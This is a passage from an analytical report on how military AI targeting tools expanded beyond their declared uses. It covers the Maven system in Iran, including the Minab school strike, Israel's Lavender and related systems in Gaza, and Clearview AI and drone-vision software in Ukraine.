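The published percentages are hard to compare because "accuracy" can mean either the share of real tanks that the software finds or the share of its "tank" labels that are right. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks and the software marks 120 objects as tanks, 60 of them correctly. It has found 60% of the tanks, but only half of its labels are right. The 2024 figures seem to measure the first, while the Somalia figure measures the second. A commander worried about missing an enemy column will care most about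 the first, but the second matters more to civilians, such as a farmer whose tractor could be mistaken for a tank.

The team also couldn't establish whether the software was better than the people it assisted, because it had no baseline for human performance. Getting one would have required giving analysts and algorithms the same footage, with the true contents known, and counting the mistakes of each. Manson gives an example of five people who watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Maven's defenders objected that the comparison would be unfair, since an algorithm can search far more ground than any staff and leave people to check what it finds. That is a good argument for using software to search, but it gives little reason to trust a particular label, which became the issue once labels could lead to strikes.

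Maven has run into the same difficulties in the Pacific. In 2023 the military began a large effort to photograph Chinese vessels and train algorithms on the images. It eventually showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model that recognised a Chinese destroyer. On a boat with a single camera, however, a drop of sea spray can disrupt the tracking. Engineers have also adapted Maven's algorithms for drones that would identify and attack targets without human involvement in a defence of Taiwan. Late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many different drones have slowed that work. If it succeeds, it will be the biggest departure yet from using Maven's technology to alert analysts.

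### Venezuela and Iran

By 2026 the Maven Smart System took in 179 data streams, including intercepted signals and some open sources. NATO had bought its own version in spring 2025. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding large language models had raised it to 5,000. These figures describe capacity, and they come from an agency that helps run the programme. Actual strikes in Iran were far fewer than 5,000 a day, even at the start.

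Maven reportedly also supported the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, but little is public about what it did. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, mentions Maduro as an example of the unknown or moving targets that military AI mostly helps to identify. Locating one man is ordinary intelligence work, so this use may have been closer to what the 2017 memo described than much of Maven's later use in Iran.

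The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Central Command, which ran the campaign, has been open about using AI but has not named the products. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, wrote on 11 March that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. Manson identifies the tools as Maven and Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses.

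Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven in more detail at a Palantir conference the next day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven combined radar, satellite, drone and communications data into one picture of the battlefield. It identified which American unit was best placed to strike a given target and drew up courses of action for that unit, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

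Accounts differ on whether software found the targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. Manson says the language models sped up the steps that lead to a decision and did not find targets through computer vision. Albergotti's sources add that fixed sites came from lists the military had compiled over decades. Manson's and Albergotti's accounts are compatible, and they help explain the more than 1,000 strikes of the first 24 hours, since a force can strike that quickly far more easily if it has already chosen most of its targets. If they are right, Maven's main contribution that day was to plan attacks on places that people had already nominated. It would have played a larger part in nominating targets later, as Iranian forces moved.

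### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more. Airwars, a casualty-recording group, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). The school, which had its own website, was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that it was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016.

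Air Force Times reports that in March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred a question about AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment while the investigation was pending, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

By mid-October, the Pentagon had still published no findings from the investigation into the Iran school strike. The White House had promised on 10 March that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding the findings in July. In October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to *Pentagon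 Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026).

Unofficial accounts point to human error and poorly connected databases. Albergotti, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, wrote in March that the base was probably on a long-standing target list and that analysts had missed both subtle changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Staff would have looked at the target again in the day or two before the strike. Anyone who noticed an anomaly could have requested a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. A later Los Angeles Times report, summarised by The Decoder, described two central failures: others missed the note of an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and the military's systems did not share data.

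According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reached the harsher conclusion in September that the United States had deliberately targeted the school building, rather than hitting it by accident during an attack on the base. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The finding is compatible with the reports of an outdated record, since staff could have aimed at the building believing it still belonged to the base. The finding bears on American responsibility whether or not software played a part.

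Maven could still have contributed to the strike without nominating the site. It could have ranked the site, matched a missile to it, or sped up the schedule so much that the last human check was rushed. It is also not public whether the analyst's note was in any database that Maven could read. Albergotti's suggestion that AI would probably have avoided the error is conjecture, made less than three weeks after the strike.

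Based on the unofficial accounts, Minab was an error rather than mission expansion. That conclusion would have to change if the investigation showed that officers had used Maven's output in place of checks that the rules required people to make.

### Does Maven protect civilians?

Cukor hoped that AI would make American forces less likely to kill civilians, allies or their own troops by mistake. During the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians. Maven was not used in the strike, and one of Cukor's colleagues on the team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. Another colleague, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".

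Software that can spot a fighter in the bushes can also spot a child in a courtyard, and a tired analyst may miss both. But detecting a person does not establish whether that person is a civilian. At Barisha, the additional detection led to an attack on three men who, according to the survivor, were driving home from work.

A Google engineer who had opposed the company's contract complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks it is easy to show how AI could help in a single case, but finds the overall effect unclear, partly because efficient targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes. If software halved the civilian deaths per strike but strikes tripled, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

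A fair test of whether Maven reduced harm would compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven is classified, so nobody outside the military can make that comparison there. Shabibi analyzed casualties in Somalia and found no evidence that Maven reduced harm.

### Planned growth or undeclared steps?

| Step | What changed | Was it in the 2017 memo? |
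|---|---|---|
| Somalia, 2017 | Theatre and enemy | Not named, but not ruled out |
| Text, photographs and other feeds, 2018 | Source of data | Yes, as other intelligence work |
| Barisha, 2019 | An alert led directly to an attack | Unclear |
| XVIII Airborne Corps trials, 2020 | Kind of decision | No |
| Points of interest, 2022 | Theatre, enemy and the army that fired | No |
| Strike planning in Iran, 2026 | Kind of decision, with language models added | No |

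Maven's growth can be seen as planned because the people in charge got what they wanted. Work called for expansion in the founding memo, included lawyers in the oversight and privately hoped for a system that would find targets. An Army corps tested Maven for targeting before relying on it. The Pentagon also planned to make Maven a programme of record by September 2026, which would give it dedicated funding from Congress, and it would be unlikely to do that for a programme it no longer controlled.

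On the other reading, Maven expanded in steps its leaders avoided describing. They kept the word "targeting" out of their discussions, did not disclose the work on captured texts and on-board AI, and gave the locations they sent to Ukraine a name meant to disguise what they were. When Barakat sought redress, he could not have known that software had picked out a vehicle before the attack.

Much of the disagreement goes away when the question of whether the expansion was authorized is separated from whether it was disclosed. The evidence suggests that from 2020 the expansion was ordered, but that officials did not fully disclose it. Commanders knowingly chose to use Maven for targeting.

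It is less clear whether anyone authorized Maven's use in strikes before 2020. Work's private hopes were not an order, and a commander's legal authority to call in an attack does not necessarily include permission to rely on a barely tested detector. Someone may have given that permission in a classified document. If not, the first use of Maven in a strike was an expansion that nobody ordered, even if the project's founders would have welcomed it. The first places to check would be the monthly updates Work requested and the steering group's papers.

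## What widened in Gaza, the software or the orders?

The orders widened first. On 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack that killed around 1,200 people, Israel's military leaders allowed strikes on junior fighters whom the army had mostly left alone in earlier campaigns, and accepted more civilian deaths per strike. Software then helped the army find enough people and buildings to attack under the new rules. The army has acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but denies that AI selected its targets.

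Gaza's health authorities have counted more than 73,000 Palestinian deaths in the war (Balmer, 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, Reuters). Either new orders or new software could have raised that total, so it can't show how much of the killing came from each.

Three things may have widened: the policy on whom officers could attack, the kinds of people Lavender's trainers taught it to flag, and the way units used its output. The policy change is well established. Evidence on the training and the practice comes almost entirely from anonymous officers, and the army disputes much of it.

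### The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

| Tool | Main inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | Surveillance and other intelligence about places | Buildings and other sites to strike |
| Lavender | Surveillance of Gaza's residents, plus examples of known militants | A score for each person |
| Where's Daddy? | Tracking data on people already listed | An alert when one of them enters a home |

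The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, reportedly attaches an estimate of civilian casualties to each site. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites press reports that an analyst only confirms the target before a commander approves or rejects it. The army's stated goal is a "complete match" between the software's recommendation and a human analyst's. A match is a useful safeguard if the analyst reaches a view before seeing the software's recommendation, but an analyst who starts from that recommendation may simply agree with it.

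*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said developers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and of a smaller armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software picked out traits they shared, such as changing phones often or belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant. It then searched for those traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100. People above a cut-off score became suspected militants. The NSA's SKYNET experiment worked in much the same way, but the officers say that in Gaza, strikes followed.

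The Where's Daddy? system alerted officers when a listed man had gone home to his family. They preferred to attack there because a home was easier to find than a man on the move. "The system is built to look for them in these situations," one officer told Abraham.

Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) describes a fourth tool, which estimates how many civilians remain in an area before an attack. Human Rights Watch found that all four tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. For example, phone tracking often locates a handset only roughly, and someone else may be carrying it.

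### The order of 7 October

In earlier wars the army assassinated only senior operatives, after assessing each one thoroughly, according to Fortune (2024). Abraham's sources said officers had to cross-check the evidence of a man's seniority, find his home and establish when he was there. They could do that for a list of a few dozen commanders.

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In previous conflicts, officers could often strike only if they expected to hurt no civilians, and limits of ten or more were rare. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select and vet targets, according to Country News, an Australian news site. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing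 Many More Civilians* says the newspaper used the group's casualty data to show the effect of the change.

The case of one Islamic Jihad commander illustrates the army's higher tolerance for civilian deaths. In 2014 he escaped an Israeli attempt on his life after warnings meant to protect civilians. In 2023 Israel struck without warning and killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby, according to The Forward's account of the Times investigation. He was a senior figure, so the army did not need a wider target category to attack him.

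The categories of target also widened. The Times described a definition that included lookouts and money changers. A lookout who reports troop positions is arguably taking a direct part in the fighting. A money changer is harder to justify as a target because he is usually several steps removed from any attack. NATO commanders had quarrelled over the same issue, how closely money is tied to violence, when they added drug traffickers to their target list in Afghanistan.

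The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that the newspaper had given a false impression of "sweeping authority" to endanger up to 20 civilians in every air strike. It said each commander still had to judge whether the harm from a particular strike would be excessive. It also said army regulations can move the power to approve strikes between levels of command, and can require a more senior officer to approve a strike when the expected harm passes certain thresholds.

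If 20 was one of those thresholds, then in both accounts a mid-ranking officer could approve a strike expected to kill 15 civilians without asking a superior. The accounts differ on whether he weighed those deaths or treated the limit as an allowance. According to The National (2026), an officer interviewed for the 2026 documentary *NAZA* said that 20 "became a benchmark", which supports the view that officers treated it as an allowance.

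Attacking junior fighters is probably lawful in itself, since the law of war lets an army target members of an organised armed group whatever their rank. The limit of 20 is harder to defend because commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and killing a junior fighter usually brings much less advantage than killing a commander. The Times reported that from November 2023 the army halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat, but the rules remained looser than before the war.

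Whether the order also expanded Lavender's mission depends on whether the baseline is the system's design or its earlier use. Abraham reports that the army formally designed Lavender to mark all suspected members of the two armed wings, including low-ranking ones, so a list of junior fighters falls within the original design. It is still a large expansion of earlier practice, because the army had used Lavender only as an auxiliary aid and had not targeted junior members in their homes. The software could apparently already produce such a list, and the order gave the army a use for it.

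### A shortage of approved targets

About 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the army's chief of staff, told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and told Halevi to bring down buildings. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion essay in +972, cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth for this exchange.

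The pressure reached the people who had to find the targets. One intelligence officer summed up the demands on his unit as "Whatever is possible, bomb it," according to Ynetnews. Senior officers had foreseen the shortage of targets. In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, published a book under a pen name that proposed a machine to generate thousands of targets during a war. Abraham reports that the commander wanted the machine to relieve a "human bottleneck" in approving targets as well as finding them.

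The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the 35 days to 10 November 2023, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. It attacked about 430 targets a day, compared with fewer than 150 a day in 2014. In the first two days of the 2023 war, it attacked 750 a day. The heaviest bombing therefore came while the army was working through targets it had already approved, and software probably mattered more for sustaining the pace afterwards. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the total had passed 22,000 by mid-December.

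Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing and that AI gave them the means. Without it, he says, they could not have killed on that scale or obtained legal approval for it inside the army's strike rooms. His point about approval is more persuasive than his point about scale, because many air forces flattened cities in the twentieth century without machine learning. But Halevi's answer suggests that the army still wanted an approved target for each strike, and software could help provide one. Ben Daniel also observes that attacks are assessed one at a time under the law, so an army can carry out thousands of approved strikes without anyone judging their combined effect.

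Nobody outside the army knows how many of the 15,000 targets came from software. The wider order would have produced many new targets by itself, because intelligence files already held the names of some junior fighters. In a Washington Post article republished by the NZ Herald, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said that a looser limit on civilian casualties combined with faster and possibly inaccurate targeting leads to more deaths. The army told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate.

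### Who counted as a Hamas operative?

Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, Abraham's sources said. An article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, puts the period at six weeks, or almost 900 people a day. The army cannot have attacked most of them in that time, since it had struck 15,000 targets in total by 10 November, including buildings and tunnels.

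The figure also depended on what the word "operative" covered. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in its training data. These workers, who fight fires and dig people out of collapsed buildings, worked for the Hamas-run government, so their phones may well have been in contact with its officials. A model trained on such examples will tend to flag other people with similar communication patterns.

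Officers also said that the definition of Hamas membership changed, and that when they broadened it, the list began to fill with police and civil defence staff. The figure of 37,000 is a poor estimate of how many fighters Hamas had, because a different definition or cut-off score would have produced a different total from the same data.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. They judged 90% of them correct, and the army then approved wide use of the lists. If the same 10% error rate held across all 37,000 names, the army had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Abraham's sources said the mistakes included militants' relatives, men who shared a militant's name and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

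A sample of that size is informative, since 300 names, for example, would give a margin of error of only three or four percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is what the checkers counted as correct. If they accepted the same loose definition as the trainers, they would have marked a listed firefighter as a success, and the true share of civilians would have been higher than 10%. The result also applied only to the cut-off in use at the time, and lowering it later would have added weaker matches that nobody had sampled.

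There is no known order to include civil defence workers in the training examples. The trainers may have used the government payroll because it was the easiest source, much as the NSA's analysts had gathered extra "couriers" by searching for a word in reports. A general who read that the list was 90% accurate might never have learned what the examples contained. The mission would then have expanded without an order, in a way that was especially hard to notice, although the claim that civil defence workers were included rests on one person's account.

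### How units used the list

Abraham's sources said that once the army approved Lavender, officers could adopt its lists without examining why the software had chosen someone or reading the raw intelligence. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm the person was a man. Hamas's armed wing does not recruit women, so a woman on the list was an obvious mistake, but this check could not catch a wrongly listed man. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could clear all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

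Other units required more confirmation. The Washington Post reported that before the war, intelligence staff needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the requirement fell to one when the war began. A soldier told the newspaper that some poorly trained troops in the understaffed Gaza Division used the predictions without confirming them at all. Someone in charge seems to have decided to lower the requirement, while skipping it altogether seems to have been a habit that developed in one overstretched part of the army.

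A junior officer told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people, without an order, to the system that tracked targets to their homes, because the number of attacks had fallen that day. He said that it seemed a serious decision and that such decisions were not made at high levels. The order of 7 October may already have permitted attacks on many of those people, but the officer decided by himself to have the army look for them.

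Officers continued to rely on software after a name was on the list. Balmer reports that they told the makers of *NAZA* that hearing the phrase "daddy's home" through a child's phone could be enough to trigger an air strike. In *'NAZA'*, an article about their film, Abraham and Szor (2026) say that in many cases the intended target had not been in the house. He could have left between the alert and the bomb, or the phone could have misled the people tracking him. Either way, the family was still at home, and officers often did not check afterwards whom they had killed.

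### The military's reply

The army gave its fullest answer on Lavender in a statement of April 2024, which The Guardian printed in full as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). In it, the army describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. The army also says it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. According to the army, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the army's further restrictions. Commanders must then assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike, and may not proceed if the harm would be excessive.

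In the statement, the IDF also accuses Hamas of placing fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools. It says a clear majority of the munitions used were precision-guided, and it denies having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a separate account of its procedure, the IDF says a trained human analyst must always identify the target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, so under these rules it was never policy to rely on Lavender alone.

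The main dispute is whether a model produced Lavender's scores. Calling Lavender a database does not settle this, because a table of scores is a database either way. The army denies that a model produced them, but this is hard to reconcile with some earlier official statements. In November 2023 the army acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The next month OPB reported the army's claim that the Gospel had helped it to identify enemy combatants quickly. According to The Conversation, an Israeli official in 2021 described an earlier campaign against Hamas as the first "AI war". None of these statements mentions Lavender, and the Gospel mainly recommends places, so the denial could still be narrowly true, although six officers with first-hand experience say it is not.

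Some evidence suggests the required checks could stop a strike. In 2025 the army said it had rejected hundreds of targets in Gaza to protect civilians and hostages, according to Ynetnews' *IDF*. Without the number approved over the same period, it is impossible to tell how strict the process was. The figure is also weak evidence about October 2023, when the army was short of targets and the reported 20-second checks took place.

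If the army's description of its policy and the officers' accounts are both accurate, the officers were breaking the rules, and their supervisors either missed or tolerated an expansion the army had not ordered. If the army did give the sweeping approval that Abraham's sources describe, it ordered the expansion and its statement is misleading. The army can avoid both conclusions only by showing that the officers' accounts are false or describe a few exceptional cases.

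The army said in its April statement that its legal policy "did not change during the course of the war", and later admitted to The New York Times that the rules of engagement had changed. These statements can both be true, because the IDF explained in December 2024 that its directives restrict commanders further than the law does, for reasons of policy. It could therefore have dropped a restriction, such as the practice of assassinating only senior men, without changing its view of the law. But someone who read only the April statement would not have learned that anything had changed.

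Outside specialists have moved towards the officers' version but cannot confirm it. *Israel's Targeting AI* suggested that the Gospel had a limited role. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, which the same author wrote for RUSI after the Lavender reports, concluded that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It added that nobody could fully test the reports unless the army opened its systems to inspection.

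### New testimony in 2026

For *NAZA*, Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The title is the army's shorthand for collateral damage. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, the army sets a "NAZA number" of civilian deaths it considers acceptable for any potential strike on an alleged combatant. One officer recalled approval for a strike on a single target in which 500 people could die.

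Abraham had already published some of these soldiers' accounts in +972, so the film is only partly new evidence. Where the film and the Lavender article agree, the same person may be the source for both. The Times investigation better corroborates the limit of 20 civilians, because different reporters interviewed a larger group, though some of those officers may also have spoken to Abraham.

The army's response changed over three weeks. On 11 September the IDF said that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served at all. It also told a newspaper, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, that trained people, not AI, made its targeting decisions. On 1 October it published a detailed rebuttal. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, reports that the army denied approving strikes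 that risked 500 civilian deaths, letting AI select targets or ignoring the results of strikes. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the army described the witnesses as junior intelligence personnel whose testimony nobody had corroborated, which is a weaker objection than saying they may never have served.

In an opinion article, *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, Zlochin (2026) argues that the film presents a system for limiting casualties as one for mass killing, and doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. This doubt weakens the film's larger claims. Abraham and Szor conclude that the army intended the mass killing of civilians, and a junior analyst is poorly placed to know what the general staff intended. But he is an excellent witness to how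 long he spent on each name and what he had to check.

The witnesses had good reason to stay anonymous. After the premiere, Israel's culture minister accused the directors of treason, and the chief of staff promised to fight the film with "every tool at our disposal". But because the witnesses are anonymous, outsiders can't check their units, ranks and dates of service, which they would need to tell an army-wide order from one team's practice.

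### Lebanon and Iran

There is little evidence that Israel has extended these methods to other wars. The most detailed public accounts of AI targeting in Iran concern American systems. Zazoom's *Come Israele usa l'intelligenza artificiale per colpire il Libano* (2026), an Italian summary of an article in the magazine Internazionale, describes the Israeli army using AI to run fast, intensive operations in Lebanon, but does not identify the tools or the people they helped to find.

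Lavender would not transfer easily to Lebanon, because its scores depend on close surveillance of Gaza's population and on examples from Gaza's armed groups. To use it against Hezbollah, the army would need new examples. Hezbollah runs hospitals and holds seats in parliament as well as having an armed wing, so the trainers would again have to decide which of its people counted as operatives.

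## What does the record from Ukraine show?

The uses of AI tools in Ukraine have expanded, but the best-documented expansion was in police work rather than target selection. Clearview AI's face recognition went from identifying dead Russian soldiers to identifying drug dealers in under two years. On the battlefield, software that was first used to find vehicles now has infantry and aircraft in its training data, and some drones can steer themselves for the last stretch of flight. The record on these battlefield tools is thin because most of the public information comes from Ukraine's defence ministry, which runs and promotes them.

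### Clearview AI's growing list of uses

The American company Clearview AI makes software that takes a photograph of a face and returns links to web pages showing a matching face, often on a social media profile. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, offered the software to Ukraine for free within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022. The company already had more than 2 billion images from VKontakte, a Russian social network, so the software could identify soldiers who were not in any Ukrainian database.

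According to Reuters' *Ukraine has started using Clearview AI's facial recognition during war* (2022), a letter from Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, suggested using the software to identify bodies and Russian operatives, reunite refugees with their families and debunk false posts about the war. An adviser to the company added vetting people at checkpoints. Ukraine's defence ministry started using the software on 12 March. The ministry did not respond to questions, and Ton-That said its exact purpose was unclear.

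The government's first public account was narrower. Later that month Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, confirmed that Ukraine was using facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers and was tracing their families (Dave, *Ukraine uses facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, minister says*, 2022). He added that Ukraine was not using the technology on its own dead soldiers (TRT World, *Ukraine claims using facial recognition to identify slain Russian soldiers*, 2022). When asked how else the government would use it, he said that most uses "would not be public", according to a later Biometric Update report.

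Checkpoint searches are therefore an expansion compared with Fedorov's statement, but not compared with the company's offer. Several later uses were in neither the statement nor the offer.

| Use | In the company's 2022 offer? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naming dead Russian soldiers | Yes | Minister's statement, 2022 |
| Exposing people who pose as someone else in videos | Yes | Company only |
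| Checking people at checkpoints | Yes | Company, and press interviews with officials |
| Identifying war crimes suspects and collaborators | Partly | Interior ministry statement, 2023 |
| Finding abducted children | No | Named prosecutor, 2023 |
| Drug cases and other ordinary crime | No | Interior ministry and a named official, 2023 |
| Economic crime | No | Purchase notice, 2025 |

The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Goes to War* (2022) reports that by April 2022 five agencies had used the software for more than 5,000 searches, on prisoners of war and travellers as well as the dead. Its sources were the company and emails from Ukrainian officials that the company supplied. A year later, in Ukrinform's *Clearview CEO Hoan Ton-That* (2023), Ton-That said 14 agencies were using it. He said that officers had caught people travelling between regions on false papers, and that the police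 had identified more than a thousand citizens who had lost their documents.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs of Ukraine's *CEO of the American company Clearview AI, whose product identified invaders* (2023), published that month, credits Clearview's software with helping border guards identify more than 10,000 people. They included Russian servicemen, propagandists, collaborators, people involved in taking children to Russia, and people involved in "criminal and administrative offenses". Administrative offences are minor and in Ukraine include parking violations, but the ministry did not specify which ones it meant.

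Bergengruen reported in *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* that 1,500 officials at 18 agencies were using the software by November 2023. The head of the Crimean prosecutor's office told her that it had identified more than 70 members of a pro-Russian militia and 198 abducted children. An official at the State Bureau of Investigation described cases against businesspeople who still traded with Russia, as well as cases unrelated to the war, such as drug dealing. He said his bureau was continuing to "explore new possibilities for its application".

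The company counted at least 350,000 searches, and the software had reportedly helped to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. That is about two Russians for every three searches, a very high rate for a tool that police were also using on drug dealers and people without papers. The totals are hard to reconcile, and either may be imprecise.

In 2025 Clearview also appeared in the ordinary budget of the Bureau of Economic Security of Ukraine. The bureau's *ПОВІДОМЛЕННЯ про намір укласти договір про закупівлю* (2025), a notice of intent to sign a contract, records a one-year licence for a single account at 1.08 million hryvnias, roughly $26,000. It proves the purchase but does not describe any searches. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Ukraine* (2026) reports that investigators were still using Clearview in June 2026 and that Ukraine had no law specifically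 on AI in criminal justice.

Most of this was ordered expansion. Agencies asked for access, senior officials praised the results in public, and Fedorov proposed extending the software to customs and banking. Many Ukrainians would presumably defend using any available tool to find a stolen child. Tetiana Avdieieva, a human rights lawyer in Kyiv, worries that after the war the authorities could turn the same searches on activists.

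The IT Army, a volunteer hacking force that contacted the families of dead Russians, may have used Clearview without orders. In a video, its members demonstrated a program resembling Clearview. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, told The Record's *At war with facial recognition* that the company had given accounts only to government officials and had no information to suggest that the IT Army was using its software. Nobody has shown where the program came from.

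The introduction to the same interview casts some doubt on Fedorov's one stated limit, because it describes investigators identifying both Russian and Ukrainian dead. The Ukrainians may have been civilians, whom his statement did not cover. Ton-That also described police identifying bodies found without papers in liberated areas.

None of these accounts shows Clearview selecting anyone for attack. The documented uses ended with someone being identified, arrested or prosecuted. A false match at a checkpoint could still get somebody killed, as Albert Fox Cahn, an American privacy campaigner, warned when Ukraine began using the software.

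### What Delta's software looks for

Delta is the Ukrainian military's shared digital map, on which troops record what they see and what they hit. One of its modules, Vezha, carries live video from drones and fixed cameras. An AI platform called Avengers searches that video for enemy equipment and marks what it finds.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, an early description of the platform, lists its output as vehicles and equipment. The ministry also reported that developers were working on finding enemies under camouflage or in dense woods. By 2026, the labelled training images showed tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, attack drones and reconnaissance drones, according to the ministry's *Smart weapons*. There were 5 million of these frames, mostly from Delta.

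The addition of infantry is the closest thing in these accounts to a wider target category. It matters because a tank has a distinctive shape and is always a military object, while a soldier and a farmer look much alike from the air, and a surrendering soldier wears the same uniform as one who is fighting. But images of infantry in a training set don't prove that Vezha marks people. The ministry still reports performance only for equipment, saying that Avengers finds 70% of it and takes 2.2 seconds per item. It does not disclose how often a mark is wrong.

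Avengers also seems to search only a small part of the video. Janes, a defence publisher, cites a ministry figure for Avengers of more than 100,000 drone streams a month. Delta carries more than 75,000 streams a day, or about 2.25 million a month. If the two figures count streams the same way, Avengers searches less than 5% of them, leaving the rest to be watched by people, if at all.

Ukraine also does not face the shortage of targets that helped to widen target lists in Afghanistan and Gaza. Its forces are fighting an invading army along a front line, and they add more than 8 million objects to Delta's map every month. Not all of these objects are targets, but a unit using the map is more likely to run out of drones than targets.

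The recordings now have new uses. More than 100 Ukrainian companies can train models on data from the front. The datasets cover different kinds of weather, which should help in a country where Maven's detectors failed in snow. Janes reports a British project that will use Ukrainian data to turn fibre-optic cables into AI sensors. Governments announced both uses, so these expansions in the source of data were ordered, and they have been fairly harmless so far.

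### Drones that steer the last stretch

Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a pilot and a drone just before impact. Ukraine sought machine vision partly to solve this problem, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone stores an image of it. Software then looks for the same object in each new frame and adjusts the flight path to follow it, even if the object moves and the pilot has lost contact.

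Software that only follows a marked object has no target categories to widen. It follows a tank or a cyclist equally well because it tracks only the pattern of pixels that a person chose. Any widening would be in the pilot's choices or orders, so an inspector could not detect it by examining the drone's software.

Recognition software, by contrast, is trained to recognise named classes of object. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes drones that recognise equipment by themselves and lock on from up to 2 kilometres away. Assuming a speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone would take 72 seconds to cover that distance. In that time, a soldier could surrender or a civilian car could pull up beside the target, and a pilot without a link to the drone couldn't call off the attack.

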